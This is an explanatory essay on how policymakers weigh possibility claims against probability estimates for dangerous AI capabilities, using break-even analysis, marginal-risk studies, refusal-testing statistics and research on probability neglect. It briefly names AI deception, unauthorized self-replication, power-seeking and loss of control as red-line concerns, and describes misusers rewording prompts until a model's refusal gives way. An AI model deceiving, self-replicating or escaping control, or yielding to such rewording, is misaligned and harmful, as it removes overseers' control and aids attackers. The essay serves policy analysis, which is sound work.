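# Possibility Arguments and Probability Estimates in Decisions on Dangerous AI Capabilities

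## Two ways to argue about a dangerous capability

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would help cause severe harm, whether a person misuses the model or people lose control of it. Developers sometimes restrict their models because of such capabilities, and governments sometimes consider forcing them to. People tend to argue about these restrictions in two ways. Suppose a model is good at answering questions about laboratory work with viruses. One adviser says that the model could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack. Another answers that the chance of it doing so in a given year is below one in ten thousand.

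The first adviser has made a possibility claim, a statement that a harm could happen, with no figure for how likely it is. The second has given a probability estimate, a figure or range for how likely a defined harm is within a defined period. The two statements are compatible, because an event with a one in twenty thousand chance could still happen. But the first sounds like a reason to hold the model back and the second like a reason to release it, and a minister who hears both has no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

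The second adviser's figure of one in ten thousand is illustrative and on the optimistic side. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic with an engineered virus, then asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting) for their own estimates. Their median for the baseline risk, before any help from more capable AI, was 0.1% a year, with a range from 0.01% (one in ten thousand) to 1%.

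### Capabilities, restrictions and marginal risk

Most of the debate is about three capabilities: helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and acting outside human control. Some groups that want "red lines" for AI have longer lists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) mentions unauthorized self-replication, deception and power-seeking alongside cyberattacks and weapons assistance.

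Some of these worries rest on much more experience than others. Criminals already use AI for phishing and malware, so the open question about cyberattacks is how bad they could get. There is almost no comparable record for biological attacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. People reason about this scenario from smaller failures.

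The harm from a capability also depends on more than the capability itself. Righetti's model estimates it from six quantities: how many people have the relevant training, what share of them could make the virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often a release would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. A laboratory test of an AI model bears most directly on the second of these. The first adviser can make a true claim after examining only that quantity, but the second has to estimate all six.

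Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and models already allow. Researchers test for it by giving one group the model and another only the internet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment of this kind by RAND, a research institute, which found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the two groups' attack plans. Models have improved a great deal since, and Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies were releasing models with extra safeguards. The reported reason was a possibility claim in negative form, that the companies' tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

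Restrictions on a capability range from filters to bans. The mildest is a safeguard on a model that people can still use. ASL-3, a protection level that the developer Anthropic uses, combines tighter internal security against theft of the model with limits on its deployment. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes those limits as designed to reduce misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer can also limit access, for instance by serving only vetted customers or by not publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy). It can delay release while it tests further or while others prepare defences. The strictest option is a ban on training such models at all. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a temporary version of this, a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

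These measures have very different downsides. A filter that wrongly refuses a few virologists is a nuisance, while a training ban gives up any benefits the model would have brought, in medicine or elsewhere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, add in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the burden can fall unevenly, and that a government which restricts open models owes an explanation to the people who would have used them. The first adviser's sentence doesn't address any of this, and it would be the same whether the proposal was a filter or a ban.

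### The break-even probability

Both advisers are thinking of a tail risk, a harm that is very unlikely and very large. Economists compare such a harm with ordinary costs by calculating its expected loss, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected loss of $1 billion.

Let *H* be the size of the harm, *p* its probability if nobody restricts the model, and *C* the full cost of the restriction, including the benefits it gives up. Suppose the restriction prevents the harm completely. Without it, society bears an expected loss of *pH*. With it, society pays *C* for certain. The restriction is worth having when the first amount exceeds the second:

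$$pH > C \quad\text{, that is,}\quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

*C/H* is the break-even probability, the probability of harm above which a restriction is worth its cost. If *C* is $1 billion and *H* is $1 trillion, the break-even probability is one in a thousand. At the second adviser's estimate of one in ten thousand, the expected loss is at most $100 million, a tenth of the restriction's cost. On those numbers, the second adviser is right to oppose the restriction.

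A trillion dollars represents about 110,000 deaths at the value of around $9 million that US agencies put on a statistical life in 2014, with nothing added for economic damage. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the annual risk of a similar event, a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities, including the ability to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is twelve times the break-even probability. If the experts are roughly right, a $1 billion restriction would be worth its cost even if it prevented only a tenth of the added risk. The second adviser's argument therefore has the right form but may use the wrong number.

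The formula works only if its terms match. If a restriction prevents half the harm, the break-even probability doubles, to one in five hundred. If the $1 billion buys ten years of protection and the probability is yearly, the break-even falls to roughly one in ten thousand a year, the second adviser's upper limit. *p* also has to be the marginal risk. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if an AI system gave a further 10% of science and engineering graduates the ability to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with operational planning. The case for restricting that system rests on the difference, 0.85 percentage points. Righetti converts this into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, so a restriction that removed the whole increase would be worth any annual cost up to that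 amount. The estimate is very uncertain, and the range around the 1.0% runs from 0.15% to 13%.

Governments already reason this way about ordinary hazards. Cass Sunstein, the Harvard law professor who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, describes break-even analysis as standard practice in US agencies when they cannot quantify a benefit. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) uses the example of a rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars. The Department of Transportation expected the cameras to cost between $546 million and $620 million and could count benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. In a break-even analysis, the agency considers whether the benefits it could not count, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child, are worth at least the difference. In the AI case the missing quantity is usually the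 probability, so the question is whether *p* is at least *C/H*.

Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that agencies answer such questions well. In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), he points out that the most likely harm may be well below the break-even point while a small chance remains of harm far above it, and that an agency that looks only at the likely case will go wrong. So *H* should be an average over the whole range of outcomes. This matters for epidemics, where Righetti's range for deaths from a single successful attack is 100,000 to 10 million.

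The formula also gives the best argument for the first adviser's side, because the break-even probability shrinks as *H* grows. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price turns this into a rule: the worse a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the species from AI. By that standard, one in ten thousand is alarming. But Price's rule governs which risks deserve attention, and giving a risk attention takes little. Once someone proposes a burdensome restriction, the calculation has to include *C* again.

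### When one side gives no probability

Suppose the two advisers agree on everything except the form of their argument. They accept that the attack would cost $1 trillion and the restriction $1 billion. The second adviser multiplies the cost of the attack by its probability, gets at most $100 million, and advises release. The first repeats that the attack could happen. Discussing the harm further cannot resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on *H*. The first adviser has not given a value of *p* to compare with the second adviser's.

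The first adviser does not need a precise estimate. Arguing that the probability is above one in a thousand would be enough, and a lower bound is easier to defend than a point estimate, although Farber warns that even bounds may be too much to expect when the evidence is thin. An adviser who argues for a lower bound has moved from a possibility claim to a loose probability estimate, and the two advisers can then argue about evidence.

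The other approach is to deny that anyone can supply the number. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations where nobody has good grounds for assigning a probability. It is named after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein applies the idea to regulators who can list the possible outcomes of a decision but not their odds, and he treats the inability to quantify as a matter of degree. AI capabilities vary in how hard their risks are to quantify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contrasts cyberattacks, where estimators can draw on vulnerability databases, breach reports and tests against real targets, with biological attacks, where the number of attempts is effectively zero and nobody has observed the full chain from intention to mass death. Estimates of biological risk are therefore structured expert opinions that nobody can check against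 outcomes.

Experts disagree about whether structured opinion counts as good grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it does not, at least for human extinction caused by AI, because they find neither a comparable set of past events nor a reliable theory to calculate from. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development without a defensible probability, which the first adviser would dislike. Others start from the same ignorance and reach the opposite conclusion, using maximin (the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad) or the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full scientific certainty need not delay protection against serious harm. Knightian uncertainty leaves the second adviser without a probability estimate, but it does not by itself settle whether to release the model.

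Some well-known disputes about AI follow this pattern. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces the dispute between the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to two sources, one of which is whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content. People who disagree about that can exchange forecasts for a long time without changing each other's minds.

### Which argument wins

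Frank Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent, gave the clearest statement of the view that possibility arguments usually win in public decisions. His 2009 paper, *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, describes a shift from asking how likely a harm is to asking what could go wrong, and holds that the second approach tends to prevail where the two compete inside a government. The main evidence is the response to terrorism after 2001 and to the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000. A possible psychological explanation is probability neglect, the habit of reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is, which *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) discusses in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks.

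Applied to AI, the thesis would be that a claim that a model could enable a catastrophe tends to prevail over an estimate that the chance is very low. Furedi's evidence for the general thesis is only suggestive, because Furedi writes as a critic of precaution and picks two episodes in which alarm prevailed. A fair test would also have to count the warnings that officials heard and shelved. The sociologist Lee Clarke, on whose work Furedi draws, presents thinking about possibilities in *Possibilistic thinking* as a complement to probability rather than an alternative, useful because large disasters are too rare to give a meaningful distribution.

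The rival thesis is that institutions mostly ignore remote catastrophes. Farber's examples are failures to anticipate airliners used as weapons, a deep-water oil rig blowout, a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown, and poor residents unable to leave New Orleans before a hurricane. Price recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA launched it in 1986 over the objections of engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, and that figure prevailed over the estimate by engineers at the agency, which was nearer 1 in 100.

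AI may belong on the same list. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. It also calculates that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on the low risk estimates it attributes to the AI scientist Yann LeCun. That result depends heavily on how the model values extinction, but actual spending would fall far short even if the 10% figure were much too high.

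Both theses may be true, for different hazards. Sunstein (2007) writes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are prone to two opposite reactions, panic and utter neglect. The break-even probability, *C/H*, helps tell them apart. If a restriction goes ahead although the best available estimate of *p* is below *C/H*, a possibility claim has outweighed a low estimate. If the estimate is above *C/H* and nobody acts, people have neglected the hazard. Cheap precautions are poor evidence for either thesis. A $50 million filter against a $1 trillion harm is worth its cost at any probability above one in twenty thousand, so the second adviser could support it too.

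## Why a low estimate cannot refute "it could happen"

The second adviser's low estimate cannot refute the first adviser's statement, because both can be true. To contradict the first adviser, the second would have to say that the attack cannot happen, which is much harder to show.

### The burden of proof

"This model could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack" means that there is at least one way this could happen. One coherent story supports the claim, such as one in which a trained biologist with a grudge uses a model to fill gaps in their knowledge and works in a laboratory that nobody inspects. Denying the claim requires ruling out every person, every laboratory and every way of wording a request. The second adviser cannot do that by finding flaws in the story about the biologist, because the first can offer another about a cult.

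This imbalance comes from logic alone, so it would be just as hard to prove that a model could never cause a trivial harm. People easily confuse it with a different imbalance that does depend on the stakes. Price cites the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that emergency rooms accept many false alarms so that they miss few heart attacks, while criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict few innocent ones. Price concludes that whoever wants to set aside a catastrophic risk carries the heavier burden of proof. But courts favour the defendant because of the harm a mistaken conviction does, and a mistaken restriction also does harm.

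### Logical, physical and practical possibility

The claim that something "could" happen is strong partly because "could" has several meanings. An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and practically possible if somebody has the skill, materials and time to bring it about. A perpetual motion machine is logically possible but physically impossible. A crewed trip to Neptune is physically possible, but nobody has the means to make one this year.

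An argument fails when its evidence supports only a weak sense of "could" but its conclusion depends on a strong one. Suppose someone asks for a ban because an AI model could let an amateur build a virus that kills billions. In support, they tell a consistent story and argue that no law of biology forbids such a virus. But a ban is a response to what people could do in practice over the next few years, so they would need estimates of the practical quantities in Righetti's model, such as how many capable people would try.

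Opponents can make the reverse mistake when they show that no amateur has managed it with today's models and conclude that it cannot be done. Their evidence is about practical possibility, which changes whenever models improve or laboratory equipment gets cheaper.

"Could" can also express ignorance. Someone who says that a gun could be loaded may only mean that nobody has checked. In this sense, something "could" happen even if the laws of nature forbid it, as long as the speaker doesn't know that. "We cannot rule it out", the reason companies gave for their extra safeguards in 2025, is a statement of this kind. It describes the evidence, so better evidence can make it false even if the model stays the same.

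### Hansson's tests

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examines possibility claims about nanotechnology. Critics had warned of mind control and self-replicating machines before anyone knew whether such devices were feasible. Hansson calls this pattern a mere possibility argument: A can lead to B, B would be bad, so nobody should do A. Enthusiasts use a positive version, arguing that nanotechnology can clear clogged arteries and that the world should therefore develop it.

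Hansson accepts some arguments of this kind. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head for fun and is about to pull the trigger. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. He should obviously listen, even though there is no reason to believe that it is. A demand to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might prove toxic after years of use, is much less persuasive. The devices might also cure people whom existing treatments can't. The visitor gives up almost nothing by putting the pistol down, so *C* is close to zero and almost any probability that the pistol is loaded exceeds the break-even probability, *C/H*.

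But anyone can produce such arguments without limit. Almost any action could set off a social conflict that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have raised, and against choosing the ones that suit a view one already holds.

Two tests are meant to catch these mistakes. In the test of alternative effects, one looks for an opposite result of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. For instance, insect-sized flying robots could serve as weapons, but they could also gather intelligence, which might help prevent a war. Hansson leaves that dispute open because a critic can reply that terrorists might use the robots too.

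The test of alternative causes checks whether the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Hansson applies it to the fear of a "nano divide" between people with nanotechnology and people without it. Any useful new technology could create such a gap, including whatever was funded instead of nanotechnology, so the fear is no reason to single out nanotechnology.

Both tests apply to the first adviser's virology model. The model might also speed up work on vaccines, which is an alternative effect. The test for alternative causes is whether an attacker could get equally good help elsewhere, which is also the question of marginal risk. If a rival has already published the weights of an equally capable model, the first adviser's claim gives little reason to restrict this one, but it still gives a reason to restrict it if no other model comes close.

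The tests have a weakness. Hansson counts a rival possibility as strong enough to cancel a warning if nobody can tell which of the two is more plausible. When people know very little, that is true of a great many pairs, so an inventive opponent could cancel most warnings by making up a good outcome to set against each one. Hansson adds that where the two effects matter equally, cancelling the warning doesn't justify going ahead. A claim that passes both tests is worth a closer look, but it still comes without a value of *p*. Hansson observes that people often try to supply one when challenged. For example, if someone says that cigarettes can kill you and is told that eggs and milk can too, they will reply that about half of smokers die early from smoking.

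### What clean tests prove

The second adviser might try to settle the matter by experiment. Suppose testers ask the model for dangerous help 300 times and it refuses every time. This would not show that the model never gives such help.

Let *f* be the true failure rate, the share of requests on which the model gives way. The chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is $(1-f)^n$. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of *f* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

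$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{, which gives}\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model gets through 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails on 1% of requests would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 10,000 times if the public made a million such requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, and no finite number would lower it to zero.

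The 10,000 is an upper bound. The true failure rate could be far lower, but a tester who believes it is needs evidence from outside the trials. A failure also need not cause a catastrophe, because most people who got a dangerous answer would have neither the laboratory nor the desire to use it.

The bound also depends on the trials resembling real use. Someone determined to misuse a model will try one wording after another until something works, and 300 prompts written by testers may not include anything like the wording that works. If the 300 prompts are small variations on a single question, they provide little more evidence than one trial. Testers who use only the most devious prompts they can think of will also overestimate how often the model fails with ordinary users.

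Nobody can run trials of a catastrophe, so a figure such as one in a billion has to come from theory and calculation, and it is only as reliable as that reasoning.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

Anyone who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance is assuming that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, bring that assumption into the open. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the reasoning behind the estimate is sound. Then

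$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

The published figure is only $P(X\mid A)$. Suppose it is one in a billion, the chance that the reasoning is wrong is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong is 1%. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total is about ten thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. *Probing the Improbable* gives a milder example, in which the chance of catastrophe given an error is one in a thousand and the total is just over one in a million.

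Ord and colleagues think a one-in-a-thousand chance of model error is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even with a patient's life at stake. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

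The main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. In 1999 physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. The calculation has about 30 steps. Even if each step has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is far higher than the calculated risk.

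The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural bombardment by cosmic rays, but observers can only live on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. By the time Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound on the risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original. The episode is therefore good evidence that experts overlook errors, but it doesn't support the idea that finding an error makes a disaster more likely.

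Physicists published no probability of disaster for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of the black-hole risk, spoke at a conference of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Replacing that figure with $10^{-20}$, which is a hundred billion billion times larger, would barely change the total probability of disaster under any realistic allowance for error.

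The second adviser's estimate of one in ten thousand is much larger, so model error affects it less. With the same one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a 1% chance of harm if it is, the total rises by only a tenth. But estimates of biological attacks are much less well founded than collider physics. If the second adviser's reasoning had a 10% chance of being wrong, the total would be about 0.11%, just above the break-even probability of one in a thousand in the earlier example of a $1 billion restriction. Price makes this point about experts who dismiss the risk from AI, and asks whether they have realistically estimated their own chance of being mistaken.

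### Does the formula inflate every remote fear?

Ord and colleagues argue that this arithmetic doesn't make everything look dangerous. Nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so that estimate needs an error term too. But there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. This is essentially Hansson's test of alternative causes.

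The answer works for pencils, but it works less well when someone has sketched a mechanism for the feared catastrophe, as with colliders or engineered viruses, because the two sides no longer cancel. Nearly everything then depends on the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is wrong. The table varies only this probability, keeping the one-in-a-billion estimate and the one-in-a-thousand chance of error fixed.

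| Chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is wrong | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The result varies by a factor of ten thousand, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how likely a collider disaster would be if the safety argument were wrong. The critics are therefore partly right. Anyone who sets that probability at 1% without giving a reason can exaggerate the risk of any disaster they can describe, and 1% is high for most disasters. For example, a bridge usually stays standing even if its safety calculation contains a mistake.

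But the one-in-a-billion estimate is weakened too. To defend it, its author needs a separate argument that the catastrophe would remain extremely unlikely, with a probability of no more than about one in a million, even if the main reasoning failed. *Probing the Improbable* also applies the method to its own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and people should take such estimates at face value, the remaining 10% chance raises one in a billion to about one in ten million.

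Tiny probability estimates are sometimes trustworthy. Lottery operators rely on them because the mechanism is simple and they have seen it work many times. The formula also lowers overconfident estimates of catastrophe, so someone who is 99.9999% sure of one should be less sure after allowing for error.

A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses helps most. If each of two independent arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. If the chance of harm in that case is 1%, the total chance of harm falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. CERN's black-hole analysis is layered in this way. Physicists expect any tiny black holes to evaporate at once. If that is wrong, the black holes should keep an electric charge, and the ones that cosmic rays create would already have revealed any danger. If that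 is also wrong, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The layers make the estimate much stronger, but however many physicists add, "it could happen" remains true in the sense that expresses ignorance.

### What listeners hear in "could"

Listeners tend to supply the probability that a possibility claim leaves out. In a prize lecture, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) describes how people explain in conversation why something is risky. They always mention how bad the outcome is, but they mention how likely it is in fewer than about 15% of cases. Instead, they say that it "can" happen, as in "you can fall and be killed."

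People also tend to use "can" for the top of a range. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) asked participants to complete sentences about laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Participants typically wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5, and they did the same for unwelcome events. Yet people who read a sentence with "can" took it to describe something probable. A listener may therefore think an event is likely when the speaker meant a rare extreme.

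"Possible" has the same effect. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) reports experiments in which 73% to 77% of participants used the highest value on a chart to complete a sentence about what was possible. In earlier versions of the battery task, such values came up only 5% to 10% of the time. A separate group of students took "possible" to mean a chance of about 53%. When the researchers replaced "possible" with a numerical probability, participants no longer tended to choose the highest value.

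It is unclear how far this effect carries over to AI, since the participants were judging batteries, diets and shrinking jeans, and nobody was lobbying them. But estimates of deaths also come in a range, and a speaker who says "could kill" may be drawn to the 10 million at the top of Righetti's. The effect does seem to depend on particular words. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) let 114 British adults choose their own probability phrase, though the sentence they had to complete left no room for "can". Only about 15% of the predictions named an extreme value.

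The second adviser's vocabulary can mislead in the other direction. In the 2025 lecture, Teigen cites a finding that people tend to disregard events that experts call "unlikely" but keep paying attention to those called "low probability". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) gives the example of a patient considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants recommended the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" of it helping, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a chance of 30% to 35%. The same review lists "it cannot be ruled out" among the expressions too vague to be useful.

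### How detail changes a judged probability

Possibility claims usually arrive with scenarios, and the way someone describes a scenario affects how likely it seems. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If *s* is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, the judged probability of a hypothesis *H* against its alternative *K* is

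$$\frac{s(H)}{s(H)+s(K)}$$

Listing the ways *H* could come true, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase *s(H)*. "An engineered epidemic, a failure of the power grid or some other AI disaster" should therefore seem more likely than "an AI disaster", although the two phrases cover the same events.

Doctors are susceptible to this. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors a case of abdominal pain. Half of them judged two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50% on average. The other half judged a list that also named three of the diagnoses covered by "none of the above". They gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69% on average. In another experiment, four groups of physicians each judged the probability of a different outcome for the same heart patient,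 from death in hospital to survival beyond ten years. The four averages added up to 164% instead of 100%.

Unpacking may sometimes improve an estimate. The doctors with the longer list may have remembered diseases that the others forgot, in which case 69% could be the better answer. The estimates for the heart patient are more clearly wrong, because every group's estimate was above the frequencies in the medical literature. Unpacking also affected decisions. Among medical students, 32% ordered a brain scan after reading a list of possible diagnoses that included serious ones, compared with 20% of those who read only "sinusitis".

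Later work has narrowed the theory. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples of an event did not change its judged probability, while listing atypical ones lowered it, possibly because people think of the atypical examples instead of the typical ones. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) reports that varied examples raise estimates more than similar ones. An advocate who lists an epidemic, a blackout and a market crash may therefore raise estimates more than one who lists three kinds of virus.

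Adding detail to a single story is different from listing several stories. Two things together can never be more probable than either alone, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that intuitive judgments often break this rule. Each step that an advocate adds to a story about one attacker, one laboratory and one virus can make the story more convincing but cannot raise its probability.

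Breaking a risk into parts can also make it look smaller. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, told participants they had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some were also shown the risk divided among seven kinds of flea, at about 8% each, and on average they judged infection less likely. Much of the drop came from a minority who miscalculated, for instance by averaging the small numbers instead of adding them. Participants who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers showed no drop. An estimator who sets out several routes to a catastrophe should therefore make sure readers notice the total.

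## How people weigh a frightening outcome against its odds

The wording of a claim can change how likely a listener thinks a harm is, but even a listener who gets the probability right can give it very little weight. A minister might accept the second adviser's estimate of one in ten thousand, remember it correctly, and still make much the same decision as if it were one in a hundred or one in a million.

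### Sunstein's thesis

Probability neglect is the tendency to give little weight to how likely an outcome is. Sunstein expects it to be strongest when the outcome arouses strong feelings. Psychologists call such outcomes affect-rich. A painful electric shock is affect-rich compared with a modest loss of money, which is affect-poor.

Probability neglect differs from the effects of unpacking or of vivid memories, which make an event seem more likely. Someone who has just watched footage of a plane crash may overestimate the chance of another one. Under probability neglect, the same person could know the correct probability and still refuse to fly. Sunstein admits that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. He also accepts that large differences in probability usually affect behaviour, but argues that they do so much less than standard theory predicts.

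The standard prediction, based on expected loss, is that people will pay roughly ten times as much to remove a small risk if it becomes ten times as likely. In practice, the amount they will pay rises much less than this, even when nothing frightens them. In a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues that Sunstein cites, people offered the same average insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. They also offered roughly the same amounts for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

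Each of Kunreuther's participants saw only one risk, and most people can't tell whether 1 in 100,000 is a lot without something to compare it with. But seeing several risks together doesn't solve the problem. In another study that Sunstein describes, people valued a reduction of 12 in 100,000 in the risk of a serious injury only 20% more than a reduction of 4 in 100,000, although the first was three times as large.

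Some of these confusions would not affect a decision about AI. The $1 billion restriction in the earlier example breaks even at a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it is not worth imposing at either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. But 1 in 650 is above the break-even point and 1 in 68,000 is below it, so a minister who responds to both in the same way will get one of the two decisions wrong.

### Shocks, fines and arsenic

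Sunstein's main evidence that emotion makes this worse is Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked some people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to name the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined some chance of a $20 penalty instead. The table shows the median answers.

| Outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance | Ratio |
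|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

The odds differ by a factor of 99. People's payments to avoid the penalty rose 18-fold, which is at least roughly in line with the odds. They overpaid for the small risk, since a 1% chance of losing $20 has an expected loss of 20 cents. Their payments to avoid the shock hardly changed with the odds.

In Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation, probability still has some influence on people's choices. They start from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, in which people act on decision weights instead of probabilities. The weight rises steeply as an outcome goes from impossible to barely possible, changes slowly in the middle, and rises steeply again near certainty. Rottenstreich and Hsee propose that strong feelings exaggerate this shape, so that going from no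 chance of a shock to a 1% chance matters a great deal, while going from 1% to 99% matters little. Their account also fits another result from the same experiment, in which people facing a certain shock offered a median of $19.86 to avoid it, about twice what people offered at 99%.

Sunstein's own experiment used a more realistic hazard. He asked 83 University of Chicago law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100,000. Some students read only that the disease was cancer, while others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes a repeat with 67 Harvard law students. The table shows the average payments.

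| Students | Plain description, 1 in 1 million | Plain description, 1 in 100,000 | Vivid description, 1 in 1 million | Vivid description, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | $71 | $194 | $133 | $241 |
| Harvard | $59 | $241 | $212 | $250 |

At Chicago, the tenfold increase in risk raised payments by 173% among students who read the plain description and by 81% among those who read the vivid one. Sunstein had predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The result was clearer at Harvard, where payments quadrupled with the plain description but rose by only 18% with the vivid one, an increase that was not statistically significant.

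The Harvard groups had only 13 to 20 students each. Students chose one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more", so one student in the smallest group switching from the lowest answer to the highest would have moved that group's average by about $60.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked Harvard students how much they would demand to accept a shock. The experiment would actually go ahead for any student whose price was below the experimenters'. For a shock straight after class, the median price was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. Zeckhauser and Sunstein conclude that making the shock a hundred times as likely made no difference. The sample of 35 students was too small, and a few answers too large, to establish that, and the average price was about twice as high for the certain shock. Still, equal medians would be very unlikely if prices were anywhere near proportional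 to the odds. Zeckhauser and Sunstein had also expected a higher price for a shock a year away, because students would have longer to dread it, but they found no significant difference.

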